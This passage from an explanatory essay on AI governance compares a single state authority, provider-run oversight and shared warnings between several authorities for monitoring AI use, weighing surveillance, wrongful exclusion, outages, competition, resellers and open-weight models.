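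Stein and colleagues reply that governments can work with anonymised data or with conversations that users have agreed to donate. This works well for statistics but poorly for enforcement, which has to single out individuals.

Exclusion without a fair hearing is already a real risk. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for when and by what standard to use it. An order that cuts off a provider can also cut off every application that depends on its models, even if the developers of those applications have done nothing wrong.

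Advocates of public oversight can answer that a legislature could write the missing rules, including published standards, written reasons for decisions and a right to go to court. A company's customers usually have only the contract and whatever appeal the company offers. But a right of appeal does little good if the decision takes too long. In a three-week suspension, the health-advice app would miss about 2.1 million requests, and many of its users would find another app. A deadline for decisions would help, as would letting low-risk functions continue in the meantime.

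Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be counterproductive because they would concentrate power in a few hands. Registration could also put small companies at a commercial disadvantage. A large developer can employ a department to handle it, while at a three-person company the same forms could take up much of one person's job.

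Hadfield and colleagues wanted to avoid this by exempting smaller models. They proposed a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. By Epoch AI's estimate, models that run on home computers should have reached that level about a year later. A fixed threshold would now cover many small developers, so the authority would have to keep raising it as the best models improve.

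Oversight by providers creates a problem for competition. OpenAI's approval rule lets it decide which routers may offer its models. Even if it does not intend to, OpenAI could use this power against a router that steers customers to a rival. An independent authority would have less reason to do that. Stein and colleagues add that publishing some usage data could help new companies by showing where demand is unmet, although established companies would prefer to keep that data private.

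Centralisation also lets one failure affect everybody. If a single state gateway stood in front of all providers, an outage would stop the health-advice app, the coding tool and the tutoring app even if each used a different company's model. A thief with the authority's key could approve requests to any provider. Engineers can reduce both risks with advance permits and several key holders, but these measures don't protect users from a bad policy that the authority applies everywhere at once.

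The hardest objection to answer is that strict controls could push the most determined users to resellers or open-weight models, where the authority would learn less about them than before, while honest users would face delays and false alarms. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2023 that licensing AI models would be neither feasible nor effective. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, similarly doubts that Chinese companies can be stopped from learning from American models.

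The evidence on why people leave is more favourable to oversight than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the demand for shadow APIs to high prices, payment barriers and regional bans, none of which involves checking what people ask. Cheaper official access might therefore shrink the resale market more than stricter enforcement would. Customers who leave also have to use models that are months behind or relays that may not deliver what they sell. These drawbacks probably keep many casual users within the authority's reach, but are unlikely to deter a criminal who needs only a good enough model.

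Some critics don't see the growth of open-weight models as a loss. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt these models and collaborate on them more easily. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They disagree partly because they have different defenders in mind. Unlike most hospitals, Hugging Face employs specialists who can start using a new model the same day.

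### One authority or several?

A single state authority could oversee AI use, each provider could oversee its own models, as mostly happens now, or several authorities could keep their own records and share only limited warnings. In a small example of such sharing, Team Cymru gave the affected AI providers the network addresses of the relays it had found, so they could look for suspicious accounts without showing one another any customer's prompts.

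| Risk | One state authority | Each provider separately | Several authorities sharing warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse spread over several providers | Best, if it receives comparable records from all of them | Worst | Good for known attackers, poor for new patterns |
| Surveillance | Worst, if it holds text | Each provider sees only its own users | Close to separate oversight, if the warnings contain little |
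| Wrongful exclusion | Affects every model, but the law can guarantee an appeal | Best, because the user can go elsewhere | One mistake can spread |
| Outages and stolen keys | Worst | Best | Nearly as good as separate oversight |
| Conflicts of interest | Political | Commercial | Both, but the authorities can check one another |
| Private use of open-weight models | Little reach | None | Little reach |

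When providers share warnings about customers, one provider's mistake can spread to the others. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban one honest customer in 1,000 per year, and the errors are independent. If every provider enforces the others' bans, an honest customer who uses all five has about a one in 200 chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of losing access to all of them in a given year. If each provider enforced only its own bans, this would almost never happen. Providers can avoid most of the damage by treating a warning as a reason to investigate, and by telling one another when they reverse a ban. They should also consider competition law, since a joint refusal by rivals to serve a customer can look like collusion.

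Sharing works best for facts that another provider can check or use directly, such as a relay's address, a stolen key or the hash of a known attack prompt. It works less well for judgements about people, because a provider learns very little from being told that a user seems suspicious unless it also sees the evidence, which is usually the private text that the arrangement was supposed to protect.

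A state can obtain information from providers without overseeing requests itself. Stein and colleagues compare voluntary cooperation with legal duties to report. Voluntary agreements are quicker to set up and easier to change, but companies decide whether to take part, and the least information may come from those with the most to hide. Mandatory reporting gives broader coverage but usually needs legislation, and officials have to know enough to ask for the right data. Stein and colleagues also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor, and that promising companies full confidentiality can create a conflict between commercial interests and public safety.

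Even a well-designed state authority has limited reach outside its borders. The US government can require American providers to look for resellers, but the sellers in Feldman's account work from Beijing, and their customers can switch to Chinese models. State oversight also has gaps at home. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk does not so far appear to cover open ones.
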